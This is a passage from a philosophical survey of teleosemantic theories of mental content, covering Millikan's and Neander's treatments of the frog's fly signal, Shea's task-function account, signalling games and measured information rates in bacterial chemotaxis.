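The consumer's needs may also make content too specific. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly, or a healthy one while a crow stands beside it. Neander objected in 1995 that Millikan's theory therefore gives the signal content like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing signals with this content only if something on the retina carried the information that the fly was healthy and there was no crow. This reply depends on a demanding notion of information. If carrying information only means raising a probability, the image of a small dark moving thing carries information about healthy flies as well as flies.

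Paul Pietroski (1992) raises a different objection with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red things and that they enjoy. They start climbing a hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, B represents a place free of snorf, although the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red.

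Millikan accepts the result, and says we should not confuse what a state represents with the properties that cause it. Nobody can see that a plant is nutritious, so if states could represent only the visible properties that cause them, a tortoise could never represent something as food. This is a good reason not to limit all representation to visible properties. It is weaker support for the claim that the kimu represent the absence of snorf, since nothing about their behavior seems to be sensitive to snorf.

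### The case for small, dark and moving

Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants. It returns to Dretske's idea that content depends on the information a state is supposed to carry, but defines information in terms of causes and doesn't require a probability of 1. A sensory system has a *response function* if selection favoured it because one thing caused it to do another. If selection favoured a visual system for going into state R in response to Cs, R represents that a C is present.

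The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a system for a sensitivity it never had. So on Neander's account the signal represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red. Infected flies are not a problem for her account either, because the frog's eyes have never been sensitive to infection.

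The distance problem arises because the system also responds to light and to images on the retina. Neander adds a second condition to deal with it. The system came to respond to a certain pattern of light *as a means* of responding to small dark things, not the other way round, so the signal represents the things rather than the light. The same reasoning seems to imply that the signal represents food, because responding to small dark things was useful only as a means of getting food. Neander's requirement that the system be causally sensitive to whatever it represents rules this out.

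That requirement creates problems for Neander's theory. Todd Ganson points out that the brain estimates distance partly from visual cues that are only statistically related to it, which makes it hard for Neander to explain how we represent distance. Oxygen-poor water does not affect the magnets in marine bacteria, so the magnets couldn't represent it if Neander's account applied to them. The theory covers only sensory and perceptual states, and leaves unexplained how we can think about tomorrow, which can't have caused our thoughts about it.

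A signal meaning *small dark moving thing* can be false, though some philosophers used to assume it couldn't. A frog with a damaged thalamus, for example, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own leg. But on Neander's view, a healthy frog that swallows a lead pellet has made no mistake. It is merely unlucky, like the bacteria near the bar magnet if their internal magnets represent local magnetic north.

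Neander's main argument is that scientists need this kind of content to explain how vision works. Mainstream theories of perception hold that the brain first represents surface features such as shape and movement, and only then the properties that matter for survival. For example, Ewert found that toads turn towards a lengthwise strip of cardboard and ignore an upright one, though neither is food. To explain this, we have to say how the brain distinguishes the two by their shape and direction of movement, and adding that the resulting signal means *food* doesn't help.

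Millikan distinguishes what causes a signal from what it represents. Ewert's experiments show what triggers the frog's signal, and we can explain that in terms of cells and connections without saying what the signal means. We need content to explain why snapping at flies keeps a frog alive and snapping at pellets doesn't. *Food* explains this difference well, but *small dark thing*, which fits both, does not.

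Each side may be right about different signals. Papineau observes that the consumer of an early visual signal is often another part of the visual system. A mechanism that detects edges passes its signals to one that recognises objects, which uses them in ways appropriate to edges, so these signals represent edges. The toad's brain also works in stages, and earlier signals could represent contrast, shape and movement while the signal that triggers the snap represents food. This would allow most of the contents that Neander takes from vision science, while the consumer would still determine what each signal represents. It would not settle the argument about the final signal, whose immediate causes are still visible features.

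### Living with indeterminacy

Another response is to accept that the signal has no single content. Bergman thinks that the theories we have discussed share a core on which both *there is a speck* and *there is an insect* are contents of the frog's signal. Bergman does not rule out adding conditions to reduce or remove this indeterminacy, but argues that supporters of these theories can accept it. They can then say that when the frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is correct in one respect and incorrect in another, and that it is more correct the more the situation resembles those in which earlier frogs succeeded. The two contents don't contradict each other, and the signal raises the probability of both. The indeterminacy is also limited, since nothing in the frog's history makes the signal about the moon.

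The most obvious difficulty is that we normally think of a representation as simply true or false. Bergman suggests that a signal's correctness need not be the same as truth, which may belong only to propositions or language-like representations. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* also resists the idea. It argues that we may disagree about whether neurons that respond to small moving targets represent prey, a flying insect or a black dot, but we are reluctant to say that there is no answer. If we did, we might have to say the same about many human brain states to which cognitive science gives definite contents.

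Millikan has never thought that a theory like hers must remove all indeterminacy. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, she accepts that it is often vague what something was selected for, but holds that this vagueness is local and leaves most contents fairly definite. In *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024), she complains that the belief that teleosemantics depends on a definite answer about what the frog's signal means has produced an "outsize literature", which has passed on serious confusions about how the theory would have to work. The debate has continued, and Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, defends another version of teleosemantics, which combines causes with behaviour.

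Accepting both contents seems reasonable for the simplified frog, which has one signal and one response, but less so for an animal that can treat the two properties differently. Suppose a toad is stung by a bumblebee and afterwards leaves bumblebees alone but still tracks them with its eyes. One state in its brain may register a small moving thing while another controls whether the toad treats it as food. We would then need both contents to explain the toad's behavior, and we would have reason to assign them to different states.

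## Shea's account: relations that explain success

Millikan and Neander mostly discuss cases in which one signal leads to one response, such as the frog's snap. In larger brains, many states affect one another before the animal moves, and it is often hard to say which part is the consumer of which state. Shea's account doesn't rely on consumers and starts from the whole system. We first identify what the system achieves in its environment, then work out how its internal states achieve it. A state's content comes from whichever of its relations to the world most directly explain the system's success.

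Shea intends the theory for the unconscious states that psychologists and neuroscientists posit, such as those that guide a hand to a cup. Beliefs, desires and conscious experiences may get their content in some other way.

### Task functions

A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or contribution to persistence has stabilised.

In Shea's sense, an outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and succeeds in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, when a person reaches for a target and experimenters secretly move it while the person's eyes are jumping towards it, the hand still changes course and arrives. A ball that never stops shaking will get to the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this outcome isn't robust because the shaking doesn't depend on any input. A system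 can produce a robust outcome with a single method. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions can qualify if it uses several cues to the season to time the scattering.

An outcome is stabilised if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection stabilises outcomes over generations, and learning from feedback does so within a lifetime. For example, people wearing goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss a target by nearly that much, but after a series of attempts they hit it again. An outcome can also be stabilised just by keeping an organism alive. The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Tumbling has often taken the bacterium away from danger, which partly explains why it has survived and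 still tumbles.

These processes usually favour the same outcomes. A mountain chickadee finds food it hid earlier because finding food has kept it alive, rewarded its searches and helped its ancestors to breed. But the processes can conflict. A rat can learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, although this does nothing for its survival. Shea still counts pressing the lever as a task function, but thinks content explains less in such cases.

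Shea lists particular processes because more general definitions of function include too much. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Under that definition, a leaking gas hose has the function of leaking if the gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to mend it. Shea also accepts deliberate design as a source of task functions, though not of underived content.

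Shea requires both robustness and stabilisation because they tend to occur together in nature, along with internal states that keep track of the world. Selection and learning make useful outcomes more robust, and animals that robustly find food survive to find more. When we discover that a system has all these features, we can infer a lot about how it will behave, which is why it is worth describing some systems in terms of what they represent.

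### From tasks to algorithms

Knowing what a system achieves doesn't tell us how it does so. Someone can multiply 14 by 23 using long multiplication or by adding up fourteen 23s. Both methods give 322, but the intermediate steps are different. Shea calls such a method an *algorithm*, and extends the term to the way an animal finds food or catches a ball.

Shea holds that there is a fact about which algorithm a system uses, and that the system's errors can be evidence of which one it is. Suppose a visual system registers the colour and movement of small patches, then uses these to work out how a whole surface is moving. A mistake about the patches will tend to produce a mistake about the surface. But if processing runs in only one direction, a mistake in working out the surface's movement will not affect how the system registers the patches.

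Each state in an algorithm needs physical properties that give it the right effects on other states. It also needs a relation to something outside the system that makes those effects appropriate to the task. Shea treats two such relations, correlation and structural correspondence, as separate bases for content.

### A device that finds its charger

Shea illustrates the role of correlation with an imaginary device that moves along a workbench until it reaches a charger. It has four internal states:

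- *r* varies with the device's position on the bench;
- *t* matches the position of the charger;
- *δ* is the difference, *t* − *r*;
- *a* drives the wheels at a velocity that depends on *δ*.

At first *t* changes at random from time to time, which sends the device to different places. When the device stops at the charger, recharging locks *t* at its current value. From then on the device returns to the charger from anywhere on the bench, so reaching the charger is a robust outcome that learning has stabilised.

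Suppose the charger is 60 cm from the left end of the bench and the device is at 20 cm. Then *r* is 20, *δ* is 40, and the device moves right, slowing as *δ* shrinks and stopping when *δ* reaches 0. If someone moves the device to 90 cm, *δ* becomes −30 and the device moves left. This behaviour makes sense if *r* represents the device's position, *t* the charger's position and *δ* how far the device has to go.

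But these states also correlate with other things. Suppose the device finds its position with a light sensor. A lamp stands at the left end of the bench, so the light gets dimmer towards the right. We watch 1,000 trips, and the sensor registers the brightness correctly on 980. On a tenth of these, somebody's shadow makes the bench dimmer than usual, so the brightness no longer matches the position. If nothing else goes wrong and errors never cancel out, *r* matches the brightness on 980 trips but the position on only 882.

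| Candidate content of *r* | Trips on which *r* is correct | Successful trips when *r* is correct | Successful trips when *r* is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | 980 | 882 (90%) | 0 of 20 |
| Position | 882 | 882 (100%) | 0 of 118 |

Although *r* correlates better with brightness, position explains the device's success better. On one shadowed trip, *r* reaches 60 when the device is only at 45 cm, so the device stops 15 cm short of the charger. If *r* represents position, it is wrong, which explains why the device stopped too soon. Misrepresentation could not explain the failure if *r* represented brightness, because *r* would then be correct about how dim the bench is.

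Shea's general criterion is that the relation that fixes content must play an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The correlation between *r* and brightness helps to explain why the device reaches the charger only if we add that brightness correlates with position, so its role is mediated. The correlation between *r* and position helps to explain this without any such addition. The criterion also rules out *r* representing the current in the light sensor, and so deals with the distance problem, which was a difficulty for purely probabilistic theories.

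As a practical test, Shea also suggests asking how much the device would improve if we strengthened each correlation. With a perfect sensor, *r* would match the brightness every time, but successful trips would rise only from 882 to 900. If *r* matched the position every time, they would rise to 1,000. The test is fallible, and Shea means it as evidence about content rather than a definition of it.

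The correlation must also hold for a single reason across the cases in which the system relies on it. Suppose a shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a plant toxin. Someone who gets ill from green meat and then avoids green leaves avoids the toxin only by luck. What they learned about meat does not explain why avoiding the leaves keeps them healthy.

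Finally, the contents of different states have to fit together. As long as the charger doesn't move, *r* also correlates with the device's distance from it. But if *r* and *δ* both represented this distance, it would be hard to see why the device subtracts *r* from *t*. The contents we gave them earlier explain the subtraction.

### When a structure represents

Places on a map stand in relations to each other that match relations between places on the ground. Shea defines a *structural correspondence* as a mapping *f* from vehicles to things in the world, under which a relation *V* holds between two vehicles exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things they map to:

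V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map, *V* might be *is within 5 cm of* and *H* might be *is within 5 km of*.

Correspondences of this kind are far too common to be enough for representation. We can pair any three pebbles with Delhi, Mumbai and Chennai, and say that one pebble "outranks" another if its city is further north. One pebble then outranks another exactly when *further north* holds between their cities, so the definition is satisfied. But nobody could use the pebbles to find out which city is further north, because they would already need to know this to tell which pebble outranks which.

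Shea therefore adds two conditions. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation between the vehicles, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter for the system's task functions. When both conditions are met, the correspondence fixes content if it plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs those functions.

The colours of neurons show why sensitivity matters. A rat's *place cells* are neurons that fire when it is in particular places. Suppose that, by chance, any two of these cells have similar colours exactly when their places are close together. A scientist with a microscope could use the colours to plan a route, but Shea remarks that the rat's brain is not sensitive to the colour of the cell bodies. If we dyed them all blue without otherwise affecting them, the rat would find its food just as well. The colours don't explain anything the rat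 does, so they represent nothing. However, activity in one place cell can set off activity in another, and Shea argues that this relation represents the closeness of places because the rat uses it to choose routes.

Shea's example of a correspondence that a system does use comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A toy car drives through a maze, guided by a card with a winding slot cut into it. A pin sits in the slot and steers the front wheels, so the car turns right where the slot bends right. Cogs on the rear axle pull the card through as the car rolls forward. If the car starts in the right place, the pin reaches each bend in the slot just as the car reaches the matching turn in the maze.

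The car works because distances along the card correspond to distances along the track. After the car has gone a certain distance, the spacing of the bends determines how it steers next, without any sensor to detect the walls. Shea points out that if the car constantly detected where it was and moved the pin accordingly, it would be relying on a correlation between the pin's position and its own, and no longer on this correspondence, even though the card would match the maze as well as before.

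Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports broad agreement that a correspondence can fix content only if it is used in a way that explains success. Williams also warns that a correspondence with one structure may exist only because that structure resembles another that explains the system's behaviour more directly. The problem with brightness and position is similar.

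### Comparison with Dretske and Millikan

In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) groups Shea with Dretske and Neander as philosophers who hold, roughly, that a state represents the information it has the function of carrying. This fits Shea only loosely, because in his theory task functions are outcomes of the whole system. The device has the function of reaching the charger, and *r* gets its content by helping to explain how the device does this.

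This avoids the difficulty that arose when we weakened Dretske's definition of indicating, because Shea doesn't define error as a failure to carry information. If *r* is 60 and the device is at 45 cm, *r* is wrong, whether or not it raises the probability that the device is at 60 cm.

Shea agrees with Dretske that a correlation can fix content by explaining why learning produced a certain behaviour, but extends the idea in three ways. Evolution and contribution to persistence can play the same role as learning. The correlation can develop along with the behaviour, as it does when people train an artificial neural network, and need not exist before learning begins. Shea's theory also covers systems in which several states work together, like the charging device, whereas Dretske's applies most easily when learning connects one state to one movement.

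Shea is closer to Millikan about which conditions matter, since both look for whatever explains successful behaviour. They agree about Pietroski's kimu, imaginary creatures that climb towards red light and so avoid predators they have never seen. Shea gives little weight to the intuition that the kimu must represent red, and accepts that if they are simple enough, they represent the predator-free direction. Unlike Shea, though, Millikan requires a consumer and does not require robust outcomes. Shea notes that Millikan's main examples seem to involve robust outcomes anyway, such as bees reaching flowers despite wind and obstacles.

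Someone might object that if content is defined as whatever explains success, it is trivial that correct representation explains success. Shea replies that correlations and correspondences fix content through their role in *causal* explanations, which we can give without mentioning content. For the charging device, we would describe how *r* varied with position and how this led the device to the charger. This seems to answer the objection, but the case for talking about content at all still depends on Shea's claim that it picks out a pattern we would otherwise miss.

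### How much indeterminacy is left

The device's state *t* correlates with both the position of the charger and the position of something worth reaching. In the device's short history these two positions have always been the same, and Shea accepts that nothing determines which of them *t* represents.

The frog's signal is indeterminate in a similar way. Like Millikan's theory, Shea's criterion excludes *small dark thing* and the pattern on the retina. It also excludes *healthy fly with no crow nearby*, since causal explanations do not normally include everything that might have gone wrong but didn't. Shea thinks this still leaves *fly* and *flying nutritious object* as equally good candidates, and suggests we could say the signal represents something "flyish".

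Shea may be giving up too easily here. Being a fly helps to explain the frog's success only because flies are nutritious, so by Shea's own definition the role of the correlation with flies seems to be mediated. A strict reading of the criterion would favour *flying nutritious object*, which is close to Millikan's answer. Shea keeps *fly* because the frog may have other mechanisms for catching other prey. Saying that all their signals represent food would lose this difference, but *flying nutritious object* preserves much of it.

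Shea expects less indeterminacy in more complex systems, because the contents of their states have to fit together. Suppose an animal sees red and green dots, and is sometimes rewarded for responding to their colour and sometimes to their movement. One of its brain states might represent that most of the dots are red, or that red covers the most area. Another might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots, or on the colour that covers the most area. Of the four combinations, only those in which both states are about the number of dots, or both are about area, explain the animal's choices well. The fit between the states doesn't settle which of these two is right.

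Another objection is that our interests decide which explanation is the most direct, in which case content also depends on our interests, as Egan maintains. Shea assumes that facts about what causally explains what are objective, and says that if they are not, every other science has the same problem. This defence is reasonable when two properties sometimes occur separately, as brightness and position do whenever there is a shadow, but it is less helpful when they have always occurred together.

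### Does success depend on the past?

Because task functions depend on history, Shea accepts that Swampman at first has no representations of the relevant kinds. He defends this with two imaginary systems that come into existence by accident. One robustly catches passing objects. The other moves its hand just as skilfully, but always so that the object bounces off the edge of its hand. If robustness were enough for a function, the second system would succeed whenever it missed an object this way and fail if it caught one.

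Suppose that a random change makes Catcher behave like Misser. We would like to say that it has started to misjudge where objects are. But if only its present dispositions matter, it has acquired a new function, which it performs very well. If catching objects had been rewarded before the change, we could say that it is now failing at what it learned to do. Shea concludes that a system's functions depend partly on its history.

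This argument shows that robustness needs a supplement, but not that the supplement has to be historical. Suppose an accidental duplicate of a person robustly tends to pick poisonous berries. Piccinini, who bases functions on an organism's goals, could say that the duplicate is already failing when it picks its first berry, because the berries will kill it.

Theories based on possible benefits face the familiar objection that they allow too many functions. Shea also argues that a benefit that hasn't happened yet can't explain why an animal behaves as it does now. This is a strong objection if functions are supposed to explain why a behaviour exists. But someone who only wants functions to provide a standard for success could accept Shea's point and explain the behaviour in some other way.

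### Are maps different from thermometers?

Artiga (2026) lists Shea among the defenders of a popular view that exploiting structural correspondences is one of the main things that make a mechanism a clear case of representation. Philosophers who hold this view usually contrast maps with mere detectors. *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (Maley, 2026) argues that structural representations are just analog representations, such as an ordinary liquid thermometer.

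In a thermometer, a taller column represents a higher temperature. Maley's definition requires the heights to preserve the order of the temperatures, so the column never gets shorter as the temperature rises. If the column moves in one-degree steps, many slightly different temperatures share a height, which limits the thermometer's resolution. For Maley, a map does the same thing in more dimensions. Shea had treated maps as structural representations and thermometers as something else, but if Maley is right, the two differ only in complexity.

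In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory accepts some of Maley's criticisms of how philosophers define the mapping, but keeps the distinction. For Mallory, a representation is structural only if the system performs operations on the *relations* between vehicles. An analog system can be useful without such operations, because a small error in the vehicle leads to only a small error in what it represents. Adding dimensions to a medium does not add operations that use them.

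Similar bee dances represent similar directions, so a bee that misreads a dance slightly will still fly roughly the right way. But Shea argues that bees follow one dance at a time and do not compare it with others, so the relations between dances represent nothing. The toy car does use the relations between points on its card. This seems to be a real difference in how the two systems work, whatever we call it. Maley's argument does not count against it, because Maley sets aside what makes something a representation and asks only what type of representation it is. Facchin suggests that much of the wider disagreement comes from how philosophers apply the term "structural representation".

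Shea also needs structural correspondence to be different from correlation, since the theory treats them as separate bases for content. A correspondence normally carries correlational information, because the structure would have been different if the world had been. But Shea imagines a possible exception. Some groups of neurons fall spontaneously into repeating cycles. Suppose one such cycle happens to have ten stages whose timing matches, on a much shorter scale, ten stages in the life of a plant. An animal's brain could come to use the time between two stages of the cycle to work out how long the plant will take to fruit. The cycle would then represent the plant's development, although it had its structure purely by chance. Once learning has stabilised this use of the cycle, the match is in one sense no coincidence, because the brain would not have kept using a cycle that didn't fit. But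 learning would not explain why the cycle has that structure.

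## Molecular signals

Bacteria, which have no neurons, contain molecules whose levels vary with conditions outside the cell and affect where the cell swims. If correlation and function together are enough for content, some of these molecules should represent something and sometimes misrepresent it.

### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

*E. coli* finds food by alternating between straight runs and random tumbles, with runs lasting longer on average when the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising. It avoids harmful chemicals in much the same way. This behaviour, called *chemotaxis*, depends on a short chain of reactions.

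1. Aspartate binds to receptors in the cell's membrane.
2. As more of it binds, CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, becomes less active.
3. CheA adds phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY, and another enzyme removes them. When CheA is less active, the cell therefore contains less phosphorylated CheY, or CheY-P.
4. CheY-P diffuses to the motors that turn the cell's flagella, the long filaments that propel it. It makes the motors more likely to turn clockwise, which causes a tumble. With less CheY-P, the run continues.
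5. Over roughly the next ten seconds, other enzymes change the number of methyl groups on the receptors until CheA returns to its usual activity, even if there is still plenty of aspartate.

Because of the fifth step, the level of CheY-P correlates poorly with the aspartate concentration and better with whether that concentration has recently been rising or falling.

In Millikan's terms, the receptors and CheA are the producer, the level of CheY-P is the vehicle and the motors are the consumer. A low level has helped bacteria by prolonging runs when conditions were improving. Its content would therefore be something like *things are improving, so keep going*, which both describes conditions and directs behaviour, like a hen's food call.

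The signal can mislead the cell in at least two ways. CheA's activity fluctuates even when nothing outside the cell changes, so CheY-P sometimes rises and makes the cell tumble while it is heading for food. The receptors also respond to α-methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that *E. coli* cannot use as food. If low CheY-P means *more food*, a cell that climbs a gradient of this chemical misrepresents its surroundings. If it means *more of whatever binds to these receptors*, the signal is correct and the cell is unlucky, like the magnetic bacteria under one interpretation of their magnets. Millikan's theory supports the first answer, and Neander's is closer to the second.

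### Arbitrary signals and selected genes

The biologist Jacques Monod thought that signals inside cells were arbitrary, a property he called *gratuité*, or gratuity. He and François Jacob had discovered how bacteria regulate the genes for digesting lactose. A protein called a repressor binds to the DNA and keeps the genes switched off. When lactose is present, it binds to a different part of the repressor and changes the protein's shape, so that the repressor lets go of the DNA. Since the two binding sites are separate, evolution could in principle have produced a repressor that responded to some other molecule. The reactions obey the laws of chemistry, but those laws don't determine which molecule switches on which gene.

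In *The Concept of Information in Biology*, Maynard Smith (2000) compares such molecules to symbols because their form has no necessary connection with their effects. Chemotaxis is arbitrary in the same way. In another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, attractants make CheA more active, and CheY-P promotes running rather than tumbling. A high level of CheY-P therefore correlates with improving conditions in *B. subtilis* and worsening conditions in the other species.

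An arbitrary link is not enough to make something a symbol. An electrician can wire a light switch to any lamp in the house, but that doesn't make the switch a symbol. Maynard Smith also appeals to natural selection. A DNA molecule has its particular sequence because that sequence specifies a useful protein, whereas a black cloud predicts rain but isn't black for that reason. On this view, genes and the proteins that regulate them carry information in a sense that allows for error, because selection has shaped both the carrier of the information and its receiver. Ordinary enzymes don't carry information in this sense, because nothing has evolved to receive it from them.

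One of Maynard Smith's examples is a gene called *eyeless*, which mice need to develop eyes. Researchers transferred the mouse gene to fruit flies and activated it in a developing leg, where a fly's compound eye grew. Maynard Smith concludes that the gene signals that an eye should develop there, and that the fly's own genes respond by making one.

Correlation alone would not set genes apart from other causes. A gene for short limbs carries information about a child's adult form, just as a baby's poor diet carries information about its growth. Maynard Smith accepts this, which is why his account relies on selection. But Griffiths, in *Genetic Information*, raises what philosophers call the *parity objection*, that the account applies equally to many non-genetic factors in development. For example, if selection has favoured birds that put hormones in their eggs because of how these affect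 the chicks, the hormones seem to qualify too. This is a good argument against treating genes as the only carriers of developmental information, but it doesn't threaten the idea that selection helps give molecules content, and it extends that idea to more of them. Some philosophers go further and regard all such talk about genes as loose metaphor, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* attributes to Philip Kitcher.

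### Signalling games

Philosophers use a model that David Lewis introduced in 1969, to explain how meaning can rest on convention, to say more exactly what selection adds. As Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020) explain in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Lewis began with simple codes like the one Paul Revere arranged in 1775, in which one lantern meant that British troops were coming by land and two meant that they were coming by water. A sender sees the troops' route and hangs lanterns. A receiver sees only the lanterns and has to act on them. Both benefit if the action suits the route, and the opposite code would have worked just as well.

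Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, so the players can be bacteria or parts of a cell. *The flow of information in signaling games* shows that signals can start with no information and acquire it through selection or learning.

Skyrms also proposed a measure of a signal's content. It is a list, or *vector*, with one entry for each state of the world:

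log₂ [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

This is the pointwise information gain from the fire alarm example, calculated for every state. Suppose an attractant is equally likely to be rising or falling, and a signal raises the probability that it is rising to 90%. The entries are log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 for rising and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 for falling.

Unlike mutual information, the vector identifies which states the signal favours and by how much. But it doesn't specify when the signal is false. In 10% of the cases where the signal occurs, the attractant is falling. The vector is the same in these cases and is still accurate, because the signal does make it 90% probable that the attractant is rising. Skyrms thinks a signal has propositional content only when it reduces the probability of some states to zero. Its content is then that one of the other states obtains, which can't be false, like information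 in Dretske's sense.

We could say instead that a signal misinforms whenever it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) point out in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that this definition also covers signals that are merely vague. A signal that occurs in either of two states and never in a third raises the probability of both. One of the two is always absent, so the signal would always misinform, even though it correctly rules out the third.

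Their own solution is to define a second kind of content, *functional content*, which depends on how the signal benefits its users. The system must be at an equilibrium that some selection process maintains. We first calculate a baseline, the average payoff if the receiver ignores all signals and always performs whichever single act is best overall. We then look for states in which the signal occurs and the response to it gives both sender and receiver more than the baseline. We weight each such state according to its probability given the signal and how far the payoff exceeds the baseline.

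Suppose that in our example running yields 1 if the attractant is rising and 0 if it is falling, and tumbling yields the reverse. Always running or always tumbling would yield 0.5 on average, so the baseline is 0.5.

| | Rising | Falling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the signal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given the signal | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Entry in Skyrms's vector | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Payoff from running | 1 | 0 |
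| Entry in functional content | 1 | 0 |

Running beats the baseline only when the attractant is rising, so the signal's functional content is that the attractant is rising. The signal is therefore false the one time in ten that the attractant is falling. If the receiver always responded wrongly, Skyrms's vector would be unchanged, but the signal would have no functional content.

Shea and colleagues use functional content to explain deception. In one of their models, high-quality males always give a costly display, and low-quality males sometimes do. Females benefit only from mating with high-quality males. At equilibrium, half of the displaying males are high-quality, and females accept half of all displaying males. Although the display rules out neither kind of male, its functional content is that the male is high-quality, because only then do the male and the female both do better than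 the baseline. When a low-quality male displays, the signal is false, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her.

*Propositional content in signalling systems*, by Birch, also argues that Skyrms's account leaves no room for misrepresentation. Birch prefers to solve this by defining a signal's content as the information it would carry at a nearby equilibrium where each state has its own signal.

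Functional content has problems too. Another model has three equally likely states but only two signals, one of which covers the first two states. The response to that signal has a payoff of 7 in the first state and 4 in the second, and the baseline is 4. Since 4 is not *above* the baseline, the signal represents only the first state and is false half the time, although no better arrangement is possible with two signals. If the payoff in the second state were 4.1, the signal would represent *the first state or the second* and would never be false. The vector would barely change, with the second state's weight rising from 0 to about 0.03. The weights may therefore describe such signals better than a sharp line between true and false does. Shea and colleagues say that functional content may be only a precursor of meaning in language and thought.

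### How much information cells get

A signal that is right 90% of the time about which of two equally likely states holds carries about half a bit. Biologists have measured how much information real cells receive, and they often report a pathway's *channel capacity*, the most mutual information it could carry under any distribution of inputs.

Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, studied how mouse cells respond to TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. TNF makes another protein, NF-κB, move into the nucleus, where it switches on genes. The team exposed thousands of cells to different concentrations of TNF and measured the NF-κB in each nucleus 30 minutes later. A cell's response could carry at most 0.92 bits of information about the TNF concentration, enough to distinguish about 1.9 concentrations (2^0.92),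 so it reliably shows little more than whether TNF is present.

Measuring a second pathway raised the total only to 1.05 bits, because both pathways begin at the same receptors and share their noise. Combining the responses of 14 cells gave up to 1.8 bits, since each cell has its own receptors.

Later work suggests that a single measurement misses much of the information a pathway carries. Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues followed three pathways in over 900,000 living cells (*Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks*). Measurements at any one time gave less than 1 bit, but whole time courses gave significantly more. Cells contain different amounts of various proteins, which distorts each cell's response in a consistent way over time. Two cells that received different doses can therefore look alike at one moment but not over several. *The MAPK/ERK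 channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour* reports that one growth-related pathway can carry more than 6 bits an hour when stimulation varies over time. Nałęcz-Jawecki, Roth and colleagues (2025) found that a similar pathway in lung cancer cells carried less than 0.5 bits an hour, rising to 3 after a drug blocked the protein driving the cancer (*Quantifying cancer- and drug-induced changes in Shannon information capacity of RTK signaling*).

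The figure of one bit also comes from pooling many cells. *Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision* argues that much of the apparent noise is stable differences between cells. *The ability to sense the environment is heterogeneously distributed in cell populations* likewise finds that most cells in two mammalian pathways distinguish inputs better than an "average cell" would. This matters for a consumer-based theory because the signal's consumer, the machinery that acts on it, is inside the same cell and could have adjusted to how strongly that cell usually responds. An experimenter who doesn't know this will find the cell's signal ambiguous.

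None of these capacities shows how much information the cells use. Selimkhanov and colleagues note that cells may not use all the information in a time course. Chemotaxis is better for studying use, because we can compare the information with how well the cell swims.

Even here, the ordinary mutual information between a cell's surroundings and its behaviour is misleading, because swimming changes the concentration around the cell and the two would correlate even if it sensed nothing. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) therefore used *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one variable's past improves predictions of another made from that other variable's own past. They recorded CheA's activity in single cells and found that, in shallow gradients, this activity carried only about 0.01 bits of information per second about whether conditions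 were improving. A run lasts about a second, so this is far less than the one bit per run needed to determine whether the concentration is rising. The cells still climbed the gradients at about 66% of the highest speed possible with so little information.

Suppose a signal indicated once a second only whether the attractant was *rising* or *falling*, with both equally likely. If each signal carried 0.01 bits, it would be right about 56% of the time, which shows how weak this correlation is. A *rising* signal would be false 44% of the time, but its functional content could still be that the attractant is rising, because a longer run helps only then. A very weak correlation can therefore explain why a system succeeds.

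The rate is low even though more information is available outside the cell. Molecules reach the receptors at random, which limits how accurately any cell could sense a gradient. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024), from the same group, reports that *E. coli* captures only about 1% of the information this limit allows in the shallowest gradients, and up to about 10% in steeper ones. The cell loses the rest mostly to internal noise. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) calculates an efficiency in reasonable agreement with the 1% figure.

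Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, reports that a simulated ideal cell using all the available information climbed only a few times faster, and suggests that bacteria may not need more. The speed limit that Mattingly and colleagues derived also supports this, because it rises with the square root of the information rate. A cell would therefore need four times the information to double its maximum speed.

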